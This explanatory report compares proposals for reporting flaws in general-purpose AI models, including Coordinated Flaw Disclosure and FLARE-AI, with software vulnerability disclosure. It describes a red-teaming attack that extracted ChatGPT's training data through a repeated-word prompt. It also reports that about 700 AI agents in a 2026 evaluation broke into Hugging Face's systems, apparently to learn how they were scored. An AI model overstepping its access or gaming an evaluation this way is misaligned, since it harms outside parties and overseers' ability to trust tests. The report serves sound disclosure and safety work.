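# Proposals for Separate Flaw-Reporting Systems for General-Purpose AI Models

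## What are the proposals, and what do they start from?

AI flaw reporting means telling the people responsible for an AI model that it behaves in a way it should not, so that they can correct it. Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which people can use in many ways the developer did not individually plan. Flaws include security holes, but also racial bias, bad mental health advice and invented facts, whether or not anyone attacks the model or comes to harm. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that reports of these flaws need their own channels. Their proposals start from the software industry's routine for handling security holes.

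People who find a flaw in an AI model have few good ways to report it. Some email the developer and hear nothing back. Others post the flaw on social media, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says amounts to public shaming. Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral student who has co-led much of this work, told Stanford HAI that neither route ensures a fix. According to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, many people never report flaws at all, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel blame missing infrastructure and the law. Many companies' terms of service ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which cautious testers may read as a ban on testing.

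Flaw reporting had improved little by the summer of 2026. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked for *FLARE-AI* did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited which problem. Developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report. People still post many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse) straight to social media. Anyone who wants to notify every affected company must send each one a different form. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting. They base this on a comparison of 12 reporting systems and the testimony of 49 experts, not a count of unreported flaws, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

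### How software disclosure works

The routine for reporting software flaws is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A vulnerability here is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, by reading data they should not see, altering it, or knocking the system offline. Because news of a vulnerability helps attackers as well as defenders, under CVD the vendor learns of it first and the public later.

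The current official description is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. In outline:

1. A researcher finds a weakness and reports it privately, following a policy that the vendor has published. The policy sets out what outsiders may test and what a report must contain. It should also include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith.
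2. The vendor acknowledges the report, preferably within two or three business days.
3. Staff triage it: they check whether the weakness is real, how much risk it carries and how soon it needs attention.
4. Engineers develop a fix, ideally let the researcher confirm that it works, and look for other weaknesses of the same class.
5. Until the fix is ready, both sides keep the matter quiet. This period is the embargo, and its length is open to negotiation.
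6. The vendor publishes an advisory with the severity of the problem and the steps customers should take.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds one more phase, deployment, because somebody still has to install the fix.

People argue most about the embargo. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since an attacker may find the same weakness independently. They also warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, which matters a good deal for AI because one flaw may concern a dozen companies.

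Publication depends on a shared naming system. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog begun in 1999, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Many are vendors that number vulnerabilities in their own products; others are research groups, national response teams or bounty companies. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides instead, so a vendor can't keep a vulnerability out of the catalog just by ignoring it.

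Two companion systems add detail to a catalog entry. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of types of weakness, used to name the root cause, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity as a number. Both came in the mid-2000s, years after CVE. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, find some encouragement in that history, because AI researchers have several competing lists of harms but no agreed one, and software security was once in a similar state.

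When a weakness affects many vendors' products and a reporter may not know whom to tell, a coordinator can step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC validates reports, develops advice and workarounds, and coordinates the vendors' response.

Many companies also run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for valid reports within a published scope. Microsoft's AI bounty, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, excluded prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions) unless the attack reached privileged information belonging to other users. Longpre and Appel complain that AI bounties often cover only security flaws, and they want bounties to pay for safety and trustworthiness flaws too.

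### The ChatGPT training-data case

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) can work on a language model to some extent, as a 2023 case shows. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr, who was working on attacks for an unrelated paper, noticed that when ChatGPT was told to keep repeating the word "poem", it eventually stopped and produced seemingly random text. On July 31, Nasr's team, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran a first analysis and found that long stretches of this text also appeared in a public training dataset. The model was reproducing text it had memorized, including a real person's email address and phone number.

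*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. Under earlier attacks, the model had appeared to leak almost no training data. The new attack drew out memorized text about 150 times as often. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30, allowed the customary 90 days, and published on November 28.

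CVD worked as intended in that OpenAI had patched the attack by the time of publication, and 404 Media tried to repeat it without success. But the embargo had protected less than it might seem. In early August, weeks before OpenAI heard from the team, several other people had stumbled on the same attack, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter, without realizing that the output was training data.

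The fix was also narrower than the problem. A reporter for The Decoder could still get the same model to repeat a word and then drift into random text by reaching it through Microsoft's Azure cloud, though the reporter could not establish that the text came from the training data. The researchers distinguished an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. The exploit here was the repeated-word prompt, which a simple filter can block. Such a filter does not fix the underlying vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized its training data and a user could make it depart from its trained chat behavior. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presented two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

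This was an easy case. As far as the team could tell, the attack worked on only one company's model, so there was only one vendor to notify. The harm was a data leak, which any security team recognizes. The researchers could also prove the leak mechanically by matching the model's output against nine terabytes of web text. A report that a model gives worse advice to one group of users than to another has none of these advantages.

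### Why propose a separate system?

Cattell and colleagues make the fullest argument that CVD needs more than minor changes. They start from the fact that everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter let one bad message through is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may only require an update to the training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Yet some outputs are unacceptable even once. People have to judge how serious a given model mistake is, whereas a buffer overflow (a program writing past the memory set aside for it) is a defect wherever it occurs. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the DEF CON hacking conference, made a related complaint to Axios in *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024), saying that one-off reports don't get to the underlying reason a model broke.

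Variation in outputs makes this worse. Models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, so a few bad outputs may be part of a real pattern, or the reporter may have kept only the failures. The vendor can also abuse this uncertainty by rejecting a sound report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

A further difficulty is that most consumer models are online services, and users cannot see when the version changes. Once the developer has altered the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original behavior. Ordinary online software has the same problem, and Cattell and colleagues note that CVE entries for it are also rare.

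A programmer can often fix software by correcting a faulty line of code, but to correct a model's behavior, a developer may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. The ChatGPT case suggests that adding a filter instead can leave the underlying flaw in place. A 90-day embargo makes sense if a fix is likely to arrive within 90 days, but memorization still had no fix two years later.

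Many harms involve no attacker, and of the reasons for a separate system, this is the hardest to address within the existing one. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, though nobody had exploited anything. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority may not decide whether to assign a number solely on the type of technology, so AI is not excluded as such, but behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The existing system has also been a poor fit for some attacks on models. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning, CERT published a note about the weakness, but it never received a CVE number.

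The catalog was also not built for flaws that appear in several models with no common code. Models can share a flaw because they were trained on similar data or have similar architectures. Under the CVE rules, products share one number only if they contain the same vulnerable code, and otherwise each should get its own. A jailbreak that worked on five companies' models could therefore end up as five unconnected entries, if it counted as a vulnerability at all.

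Some of this calls only for better evidence or a wider scope in existing channels, not a new institution. Under the CVE Program's rules, an authority that is unsure about a "vulnerability-like" issue should err on the side of giving it a number, and the program must consider changing its rules if a consensus forms around such issues. The proposals differ in how much they would build from scratch and how much they would add to existing systems. Longpre, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Sean McGregor of the UL Research Institutes each worked on more than one of them, so the proposals' agreement on the diagnosis is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if all five were independent.

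### The proposals in order

- February 2024: Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), under which outsiders report behavior that departs from a developer's model card (its public document on what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails) and an independent panel settles disputes.
- June 2024: *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) sets out an early-warning clearinghouse, loosely based on CVD, to tell government agencies and companies about model abilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security and may also serve defense.
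- August 2024: At DEF CON in Las Vegas, 495 participants try out CFD by preparing 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for cash rewards.
- March 2025: Longpre and Appel, with 32 co-authors, call for standardized flaw reports, legal protection for outside testers and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected.
- June 2026: Longpre and colleagues present FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that lets a person fill in one form and send the result to many developers, coordinators and incident databases.

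## What is an AI flaw, and how does it differ from a vulnerability or an incident?

Researchers who want people to report AI "flaws" define the word in different ways. Cattell and colleagues, who proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD) in 2024, define a flaw as model behavior that departs from the developer's stated purpose for the model. Longpre and colleagues, who built FLARE-AI, define it as anything that lets an AI system break a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not the policy is written down.

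Both definitions overlap with terms that other organizations use. The CVE Program catalogs vulnerabilities. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, tracks "incidents" and "hazards". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines both terms on the OECD's behalf.

| Term | What counts | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| CVE vulnerability | A weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability; conditions or behavior that allow a breach of security policy | The authority that issues the CVE number, usually the vendor |
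| OECD incident | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm | Each government, working from a shared list of harms |
| OECD hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | Each government, working from the same list |
| CFD flaw | Unexpected model behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope | The developer, in the model card |
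| FLARE-AI flaw | Conditions or behavior that allow a breach of any explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | Nobody in particular |

An incident is an event that has happened. A vulnerability or a flaw is an ongoing property of a system and may never hurt anyone. A hazard can be either a dangerous situation or a near miss.

### What each definition covers

The CVE definition of a vulnerability has two halves separated by a semicolon, and it is unclear whether a problem must meet both. The first half is about exploiting a weakness. The second covers conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same words, except that the policy may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. A FLARE-AI flaw is therefore roughly a vulnerability that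 need not involve security. It includes everything the CVE Program would catalog, as well as biased decisions, bad advice and invented facts.

A CFD flaw is narrower than a vulnerability in one respect, because only model behavior counts. A bug in a chatbot's website that shows one customer another customer's conversations would be a vulnerability but not a CFD flaw. It is broader in another respect, because nobody needs to be at risk. Cattell and colleagues include a model's expected performance in its "intent", so a model that falls short of its documented performance has a flaw even if the shortfall is harmless. They also include known limitations in its "scope", so a failing is no longer unexpected once the developer has listed it.

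The OECD bases its definitions on harm. This covers injury to people's physical or mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial and reputational losses to organizations count as harm to property. Harm may be indirect and may occur before a model's release, for instance if a developer infringes copyright while training it.

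Definitions of "incident" vary. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, while acknowledging that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues explain in *Position* (2024) that in computer security, an incident includes anything that potentially jeopardizes a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Longpre and colleagues include policy violations as well as harm and loss. A break-in that damages nothing therefore counts as an incident for a security team and on the FLARE-AI form, but probably only as a hazard for the OECD.

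Longpre and colleagues also define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference they give is that safety engineers commonly use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" for threats to software. The FLARE-AI form asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. This distinction is more useful because it affects how dangerous it would be to publish the report.

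The definitions differ most in who sets the standard. Under CFD, the developer sets it by publishing a model card. The card gives both sides a text to argue over, but a developer can keep problems from counting as flaws by promising very little. McGregor and colleagues concluded after trying out CFD at DEF CON that nobody can show a model violates its design intent unless the developer has stated that intent. Cattell and colleagues partly address this problem by letting the scope expand to include common uses the developer did not foresee.

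FLARE-AI's "implicit policy" closes the loophole because a reporter can appeal to an expectation that the developer never wrote down, such as that a chatbot should not encourage self-harm. However, people will disagree about which implicit policies exist. Longpre and colleagues accept that deciding what is reportable involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and that others may dispute their choices.

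### Six cases

The court filings mentioned below are those McGregor and colleagues cite, numbered 541 and 623 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The break-in, also mentioned below, happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

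The entries are readings of the definitions, not rulings by the organizations behind them.

| Case | CVE vulnerability? | OECD incident or hazard? | CFD flaw? | FLARE-AI flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks data from another user's account | Yes | Incident, if it breaches privacy rights | Only if the model caused the leak, not the software around it | Yes |
| A jailbreak | Usually not | Hazard; incident once it leads to harm | Yes, if the model card promises that the model will refuse | Yes |
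| Court filings with invented case law | No | Incident | Depends on what the model card promises about accuracy | Yes: the model's tendency to invent cases |
| A biased hiring model | No | Hazard before use; incident once it violates applicants' rights | Yes, if the developer claimed it was unbiased | Yes |
| Flattery that is minor for one user and serious across millions | No | Hazard; incident if users' health suffers | Only if the model card rules it out | Yes |
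| The Hugging Face break-in | Not the agents' behavior, but possibly the weaknesses they used | Incident if it caused harm, otherwise hazard | Unclear | Yes |

Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. Nobody expects a model's refusals to be perfect, so this rule would exclude most jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got an agent to hand over private files would be more likely to count, because it would have a clear security impact.

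In the court filings example, each filing is an incident, and the model's tendency to invent cases is the possible flaw. McGregor and colleagues leave open whether such errors are to be expected from a system with a known failure rate or are a sign of a deeper problem. If the developer had clearly warned that the model makes up citations, a CFD report might lead to no action, despite the harm.

Whether bias counts as a flaw also depends on the model's documentation. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has verified as unbiased, but which later proves to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. That bias is a flaw because the developer had claimed the model was unbiased. If the developer had instead said that the model was unsuitable for hiring, an employer who used it anyway would bear more of the blame and the case for a CFD flaw would be weaker,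 although the applicants would be no better off.

Flattery is hard to capture in any definition based on events, because a single flattering answer rarely does measurable harm. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one, but someone must still show that harm occurred. Academics consulted for FLARE-AI pointed out that flattery and subtle misinformation may look minor for an individual but become severe at scale. Longpre and colleagues responded by giving the form separate severity ratings for individuals and society.

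The OECD definition fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well. It includes harm from developing an AI system, so it can apply even though the agents were still being tested and not yet working for customers. Its classification as an incident or a hazard depends on whether the break-in harmed Hugging Face or anyone else. CFD fits less well because a model card describes what a model is for and may not cover how agents should behave in a test.

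Any weakness that the agents exploited in a publicly available product could get a CVE number, but one in a private test environment normally would not, because the CVE rules exclude products that were never public. Fixing either weakness would still leave OpenAI's agents inclined to attack outside systems. A flaw report would describe that tendency.

### Could "vulnerability" stretch to cover flaws?

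The CVE Program's rules, last revised in August 2026, contain no separate test for AI. In October 2025, the program's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when problems in AI products should get CVE numbers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in how software unpacks saved model files. The group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

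During 2026 the CVE Program gave much of its attention to a different subject, the use of AI to find bugs in ordinary software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions under which AI companies may assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover. Participants in a July 30 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described a rising volume of reports that adds work at every stage, from triage to repair. This workload is a practical reason not to send the same people reports of bias and bad advice.

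There is still a good case for widening the definition of "vulnerability" instead of building something new. The CVE rules allow for "sociotechnical" change. As people became less tolerant of sending data unencrypted, for example, the program could start treating it as a vulnerability. People could become less tolerant of manipulable models in the same way.

Prompt injection already has its own entry in the list of weakness types. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists a numbered vulnerability of that type in GitLab, a platform for software developers. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. The catalog of numbered vulnerabilities has enough AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 for a large-scale analysis, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*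 (Maugeri, 2025).

The US government's AI Action Plan also encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms", as Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* points out. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, but its point about reuse is reasonable because the CVE system already has a numbering system, coordinators and thousands of people who know how to use it.

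The chipmaker NVIDIA takes the opposite view. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says the answer to both is almost always no. It compares models to databases. When an attacker extracts data by entering commands in a web form, the fault lies with the application that passed the commands to the database, which worked as designed. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned in training, because the poisoned file is distinct, and users can identify and remove it.

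This argument is stronger for bias than for leaks. NVIDIA counts memorized training data as a normal statistical behavior of models, and says the surrounding application should contain such behaviors. But ChatGPT's 2023 leak of personal details was a loss of confidentiality on any ordinary reading, and a prompt filter in the application would not have fixed it. NVIDIA's description of CVE policy also leaves out the second half of the definition, which covers implicit security policies.

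Another obstacle, according to Bieringer and colleagues, is that outsiders struggle to verify a report because AI companies tend to keep their models and data secret, whereas researchers can usually inspect the software behind a CVE entry. Bieringer and colleagues consider adapting existing processes "doomed to fail", which seems too strong given the GitLab entry.

A wider definition of "vulnerability" could plausibly include data leaks, prompt injection and some jailbreaks. To include invented case law, biased hiring or flattery, it would have to drop the reference to security, which would make it the same as the FLARE-AI definition of a flaw. Counting invented case law as a security problem because it lacks "integrity", which international standards define as accuracy and completeness, would also make every wrong answer from a chatbot a vulnerability and the catalog useless.

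### What depends on the label

The term "hazard" could replace "flaw" more easily than "vulnerability" could. A hazard requires neither an attacker nor actual harm, and Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context among hazards. All six cases fit somewhere in the OECD scheme. Calling a problem a "flaw" mainly changes what the reporter has to show, which is that a standard was broken rather than that harm could plausibly result.

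It may also change what the report contains. Bieringer and colleagues examined the OECD's common format for reporting incidents and found 29 fields on matters such as who was harmed and how, but none on attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness. An engineer could do little with such a report. But the OECD could add fields to its format without anyone creating a new category.

The better argument for a new category is that developers' current reporting systems leave a gap. Four of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and early 2026 belonged to AI developers. The forms from Anthropic and Google and one of OpenAI's were for vulnerabilities, OpenAI's other form was for safety incidents, and none covered hazards. If a tester had discovered, before any employer used a model, that it marked down women's job applications, the tester would have had no suitable form. Developers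 could fill this gap by accepting reports of either "hazards" or "flaws", and both would serve the tester equally well.

The label also determines who reads a report. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on CVE numbers, and directs people who find them to other channels. Google sends three of its four categories of prompt attack to its vulnerability program and handles content violations elsewhere. OpenAI also generally does not reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, so even a leak from another user's ChatGPT account, the clearest vulnerability of the six cases, would probably never appear in the public CVE catalog.

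How a flaw is labeled also affects whether the person who reports it gets paid, because AI bounties often cover only security flaws. Companies could pay for reports of other flaws too. Longpre and colleagues note that Twitter once ran a bounty for bias in the algorithm that cropped users' photos.

Vulnerability and incident reporting also differ in secrecy. People who handle vulnerabilities expect an embargo, while incident databases mostly exist to inform the public. Bieringer and colleagues found that five of the nine databases and collections they reviewed drew on public sources such as research papers and news reports. They also warn that incident reporting lacks procedures for telling only those who need to prepare a defense. If someone files a working jailbreak as an incident, attackers may read about it before the developer acts.

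Legal reporting duties mostly apply to incidents. Bieringer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires AI incidents to be reported based on their harm and impact, not their security cause. A developer that learns of even a serious flaw may therefore not have to file an incident report with regulators until someone is harmed.

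## How does Coordinated Flaw Disclosure work?

Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), reports about an AI system are judged against its model card, and an independent panel settles disputes. Cattell and Ghosh set out the first version in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* in February 2024. The version that Cattell and colleagues published that October added a way to handle uses the vendor had not planned for.

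In a note on AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell calls these the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. He adds that the paper says little about drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the process.

### What the vendor publishes

The vendor's card covers the complete system, including any filters around the model, because the whole can behave differently from its parts. A vendor might admit that its language model can produce hate speech, add a second model that blocks hate speech, and claim that the system produces none. Anyone who then gets the system to produce hate speech can report it as a flaw.

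The card has to state the system's "intent" and its "scope". Intent is what the system is for and how well it should work, written as a mission statement plus as many precise measures as possible. For an image generator, Cattell and Ghosh suggest the mission of producing images that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. One measure of this would be whether pictures of people in a given career reflect US demographic rates.

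The scope lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within about a year. For example, a vendor could state that prompt injection is out of scope because its language model has no protections.

In bug bounties, "scope" has a broader meaning than in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It covers the products and kinds of problems that hackers may report. Cattell and Ghosh separate intent from scope because two models with identical inputs and outputs can have very different purposes. The intent includes the acceptable failure rate.

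### From report to decision

A reporter submits inputs, called samples, with the outputs that the system should not have produced, and argues that they contradict the card. One sample can be enough. For example, Cattell and Ghosh think Google's image classifier labeling a Black person as a gorilla deserved a coordinated disclosure even if it happened once. They would rather users flag ordinary isolated mistakes inside the product, as they do when marking an email as spam. Bugs in the software around the model still go to the CVE numbering authority for that software.

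The report then goes through these steps:

1. In triage, the vendor checks that the samples and outputs support the report. If they don't, it rejects the report on technical grounds.
2. In review, the vendor decides whether the problem is within scope and violates the intent. If the data point the right way but are incomplete or flawed, the vendor can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds.
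3. After any rejection, the reporter can appeal to the panel. If the vendor argues that the samples are unrepresentative, the panel can ask for internal data to back that up, and the panel and vendor decide together whether the reporter may see it.
4. If the panel upholds the report, it recognizes the flaw, and the vendor is supposed to start fixing it.

Cattell and Ghosh also want the reporting platform to verify samples automatically, by running them on the live system and checking whether it behaves as the reporter claims. This would save the vendor work and give the reporter proof of the behavior in case the vendor later changes the model.

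Once the vendor or panel accepts a report, the platform keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, since an old flaw may return in a later model. But Cattell and Ghosh also want error reports to feed into the vendor's training data, which could undermine this check. A model trained on the reported samples may pass every rerun and still fail on other inputs, much as filtering one prompt left ChatGPT's memorization in place. New samples of the same kind would be a better test.

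### A worked example

Cattell and Ghosh illustrate intent and scope with examples that together form a short card for a malware detector. The vendor states that the detector classifies Windows program files as malicious or benign and counts adware as malicious. For customers with over 100 endpoints (computers and other devices running the software), the vendor claims a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 on each customer's cumulative data. The vendor excludes packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that its contents are hard to inspect.

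Suppose a company with 400 endpoints runs the detector on 10,000 files it believes are harmless and gets 30 false alarms. At the claimed rate of 0.001, it should get about 10. Its measured rate is 30 / 10,000 = 0.003, three times the claim.

The company submits all 10,000 files with the detector's verdicts, because a rate cannot be calculated from the 30 flagged files alone. The platform reruns the detector on the files and confirms the 30 alarms.

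In triage, the vendor checks whether those alarms were false. If eight of the 30 files contain adware, 22 false alarms remain among 9,992 harmless files, a rate of about 0.0022, which is still more than double the claimed rate. If 21 contained adware, the rate would fall to about 0.0009 and the vendor could reject the report on technical grounds.

In review, the vendor confirms that the company has over 100 endpoints. A company with 80 would not qualify, however bad its results. Next the vendor checks for packed files, which are excluded, presumably because packing helps malware escape detection. But the vendor could also use this exclusion to dismiss false alarms on harmless packed programs.

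The vendor's best defense is probably statistical. Its claim covers everything the detector has scanned for the company, and the company tested only a selection. Suppose the detector has scanned two million harmless files and, by the vendor's count, raised 1,400 false alarms, a rate of 0.0007, which is within the claim. A fair sample would almost never produce 30 false alarms where 10 were expected, so the dispute is about how the company chose its files. Perhaps most were in-house engineering tools, which the detector treats as unusual. The vendor rejects the report.

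The company can't check the figure of 1,400, so it appeals. The panel gets the vendor's records and asks how the vendor knows which alarms were false. If the vendor counted only alarms that the company's staff had complained about, 1,400 is too low. The panel might have specialists examine a random sample of the flagged files. If they estimate 5,000 false alarms, the true rate is 0.0025 and the panel recognizes the flaw. If they confirm the vendor's figure, the company loses even though the detector keeps blocking its engineers' tools, because the vendor never promised that the detector would perform equally well on every type of file.

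A vendor that loses could respond in several ways. It could make the detector less sensitive, but that might let more malware through, and the vendor has promised to miss no more than a tenth. It could also retrain the detector or change the card to claim a rate of 0.003. Cattell and Ghosh expect reports to make cards more precise, so they might accept a changed card, and customers would at least know how the detector performs.

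### What changes from the CVE process

CFD follows the same basic order as the CVE process. The vendor receives the report first and makes the initial decision, another party can review a dispute, and recognized problems go into a shared public record. CFD differs mainly in the standard used to judge reports and in who judges them.

| | CVE process | CFD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One definition of "vulnerability" for all products | The card for each system |
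| First decision | Usually the vendor | The vendor |
| Appeal | The CVE Program's own hierarchy | An independent panel, which can see confidential vendor data |
| Evidence | Reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists | Samples and outputs that contradict the card, and a fair sample where the card gives a rate |
| After acceptance | A public record, updated when important facts change | Samples kept and rerun on later versions |

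Because each system is judged against its own standard, the same behavior can be a flaw in one product but not in another. A tendency to produce violent images would violate the card of an image generator sold as safe for children, but might not violate that of one sold to makers of horror films.

Cattell and Ghosh say that vendors should not have sole authority to recognize a flaw, and describe this as a significant departure from the way vendors issue CVE numbers. However, vendors did not have final authority over CVE numbers either. Under a dispute policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted, anyone who disagrees with a record first writes to the numbering authority responsible for it, which has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and normally five more to decide. The disputing party can then take the dispute to the authority's supervising "Root", to a top-level Root, and possibly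 to a Council of Roots, whose decision is final. The same policy covers disagreements over whether to issue a number at all.

If a vendor that is not a numbering authority refuses to request a number or cannot be reached, the person who found the vulnerability can request one directly from MITRE, the program's secretariat.

The CFD panel is new mainly because its members would come from outside that hierarchy and would have to make different kinds of judgment. Suppose a hiring model's results differ slightly from the demographic split that the vendor promised. If the card allows no margin of error, this is strictly a violation. Cattell and Ghosh think the panel still might not recognize it if the difference is within industry standards, so the card isn't quite the only standard. They also describe a moderation system whose vendor promises both political neutrality and enforcement of its rules.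 If one political group breaks the rules much more often than another, the vendor may be unable to keep both promises, and the panel must decide which matters more.

When the evidence doesn't show who is right in a dispute, the CVE program can publish a record with a "disputed" tag. CFD will probably need something similar. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the call for hackers to join the first trial of CFD, predicts that some disputes will be undecidable and points out that both sides can lie with statistics.

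### Vendors that promise little

Cattell and Ghosh compare the model cards for two language models from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, to show how much CFD depends on what vendors promise. They call Meta's card extensive, but Mistral's too sparse and incomplete for a process like CFD.

Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* is a few lines long. Mistral lists three features of the architecture, claims that the model beats the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark it tested, and warns that the model has no moderation mechanisms. Mistral doesn't state an intended use, so about the only flaw anyone could report is an error in the benchmark claim.

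404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reports that Mistral added the warning to the model's Hugging Face page only after the initial release. Mistral put a similar statement on its own release page after Paul Röttger, a safety researcher, posted on Twitter about the model's responses. Röttger had compiled 178 questions and answers, some of which contained instructions for serious crimes. If vendors can rewrite a card after someone finds a problem, CFD needs dated versions of each card and a rule that the version in force when the test took place applies.

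A developer can publish a sparse model card without being evasive. Mistral 7B, for example, is a base model meant for other developers to adapt and build into their own products. Mistral's warning is accurate and useful to those developers, and a company that turned the model into a chatbot would need its own model card.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* comes with a much fuller model card. Meta intends the model for commercial and research use in English, with the tuned versions meant for assistant-like chat, and rules out use in other languages. The card also reports safety results, including that at most 0.01% of the chat versions' outputs on the ToxiGen benchmark were toxic. But Meta adds that the model may sometimes produce "inaccurate, biased or other objectionable responses". If a panel treated that warning as part of the model's scope, the warning would excuse almost any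 bad answer. A reporter could dispute the toxicity score but would struggle to show that a piece of biased advice was a flaw.

McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) argue in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that large language models "cannot be flawed" under the CFD definition, because developers list the models' properties without stating intent and scope. That seems too strong for Llama 2, since Meta names intended and excluded uses, but it describes Mistral's card well.

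Vendors also have a reason to keep their model cards vague, because a precise promise attracts flaw reports that a competitor's vague one does not. A company buying a malware detector may be able to insist on a stated error rate, but someone using a free chatbot has no such leverage. Cattell and Ghosh call for common standards for model cards, which would help if they required measurable claims about likely uses.

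### The common use clause

Under the "common use" clause in the published version of CFD, a widespread use can come into scope even if the vendor never planned for it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee give this decision to the panel, which first decides whether the use is common. If it is, the panel assesses how severe and widespread the harm is and consults the vendor about technical constraints. It can then recommend bringing the problem into the CFD process at once, suggest adding the use to a later card, or advise on temporary safeguards. It can also decide that the problem remains out of scope but is harmful enough for the public to know about.

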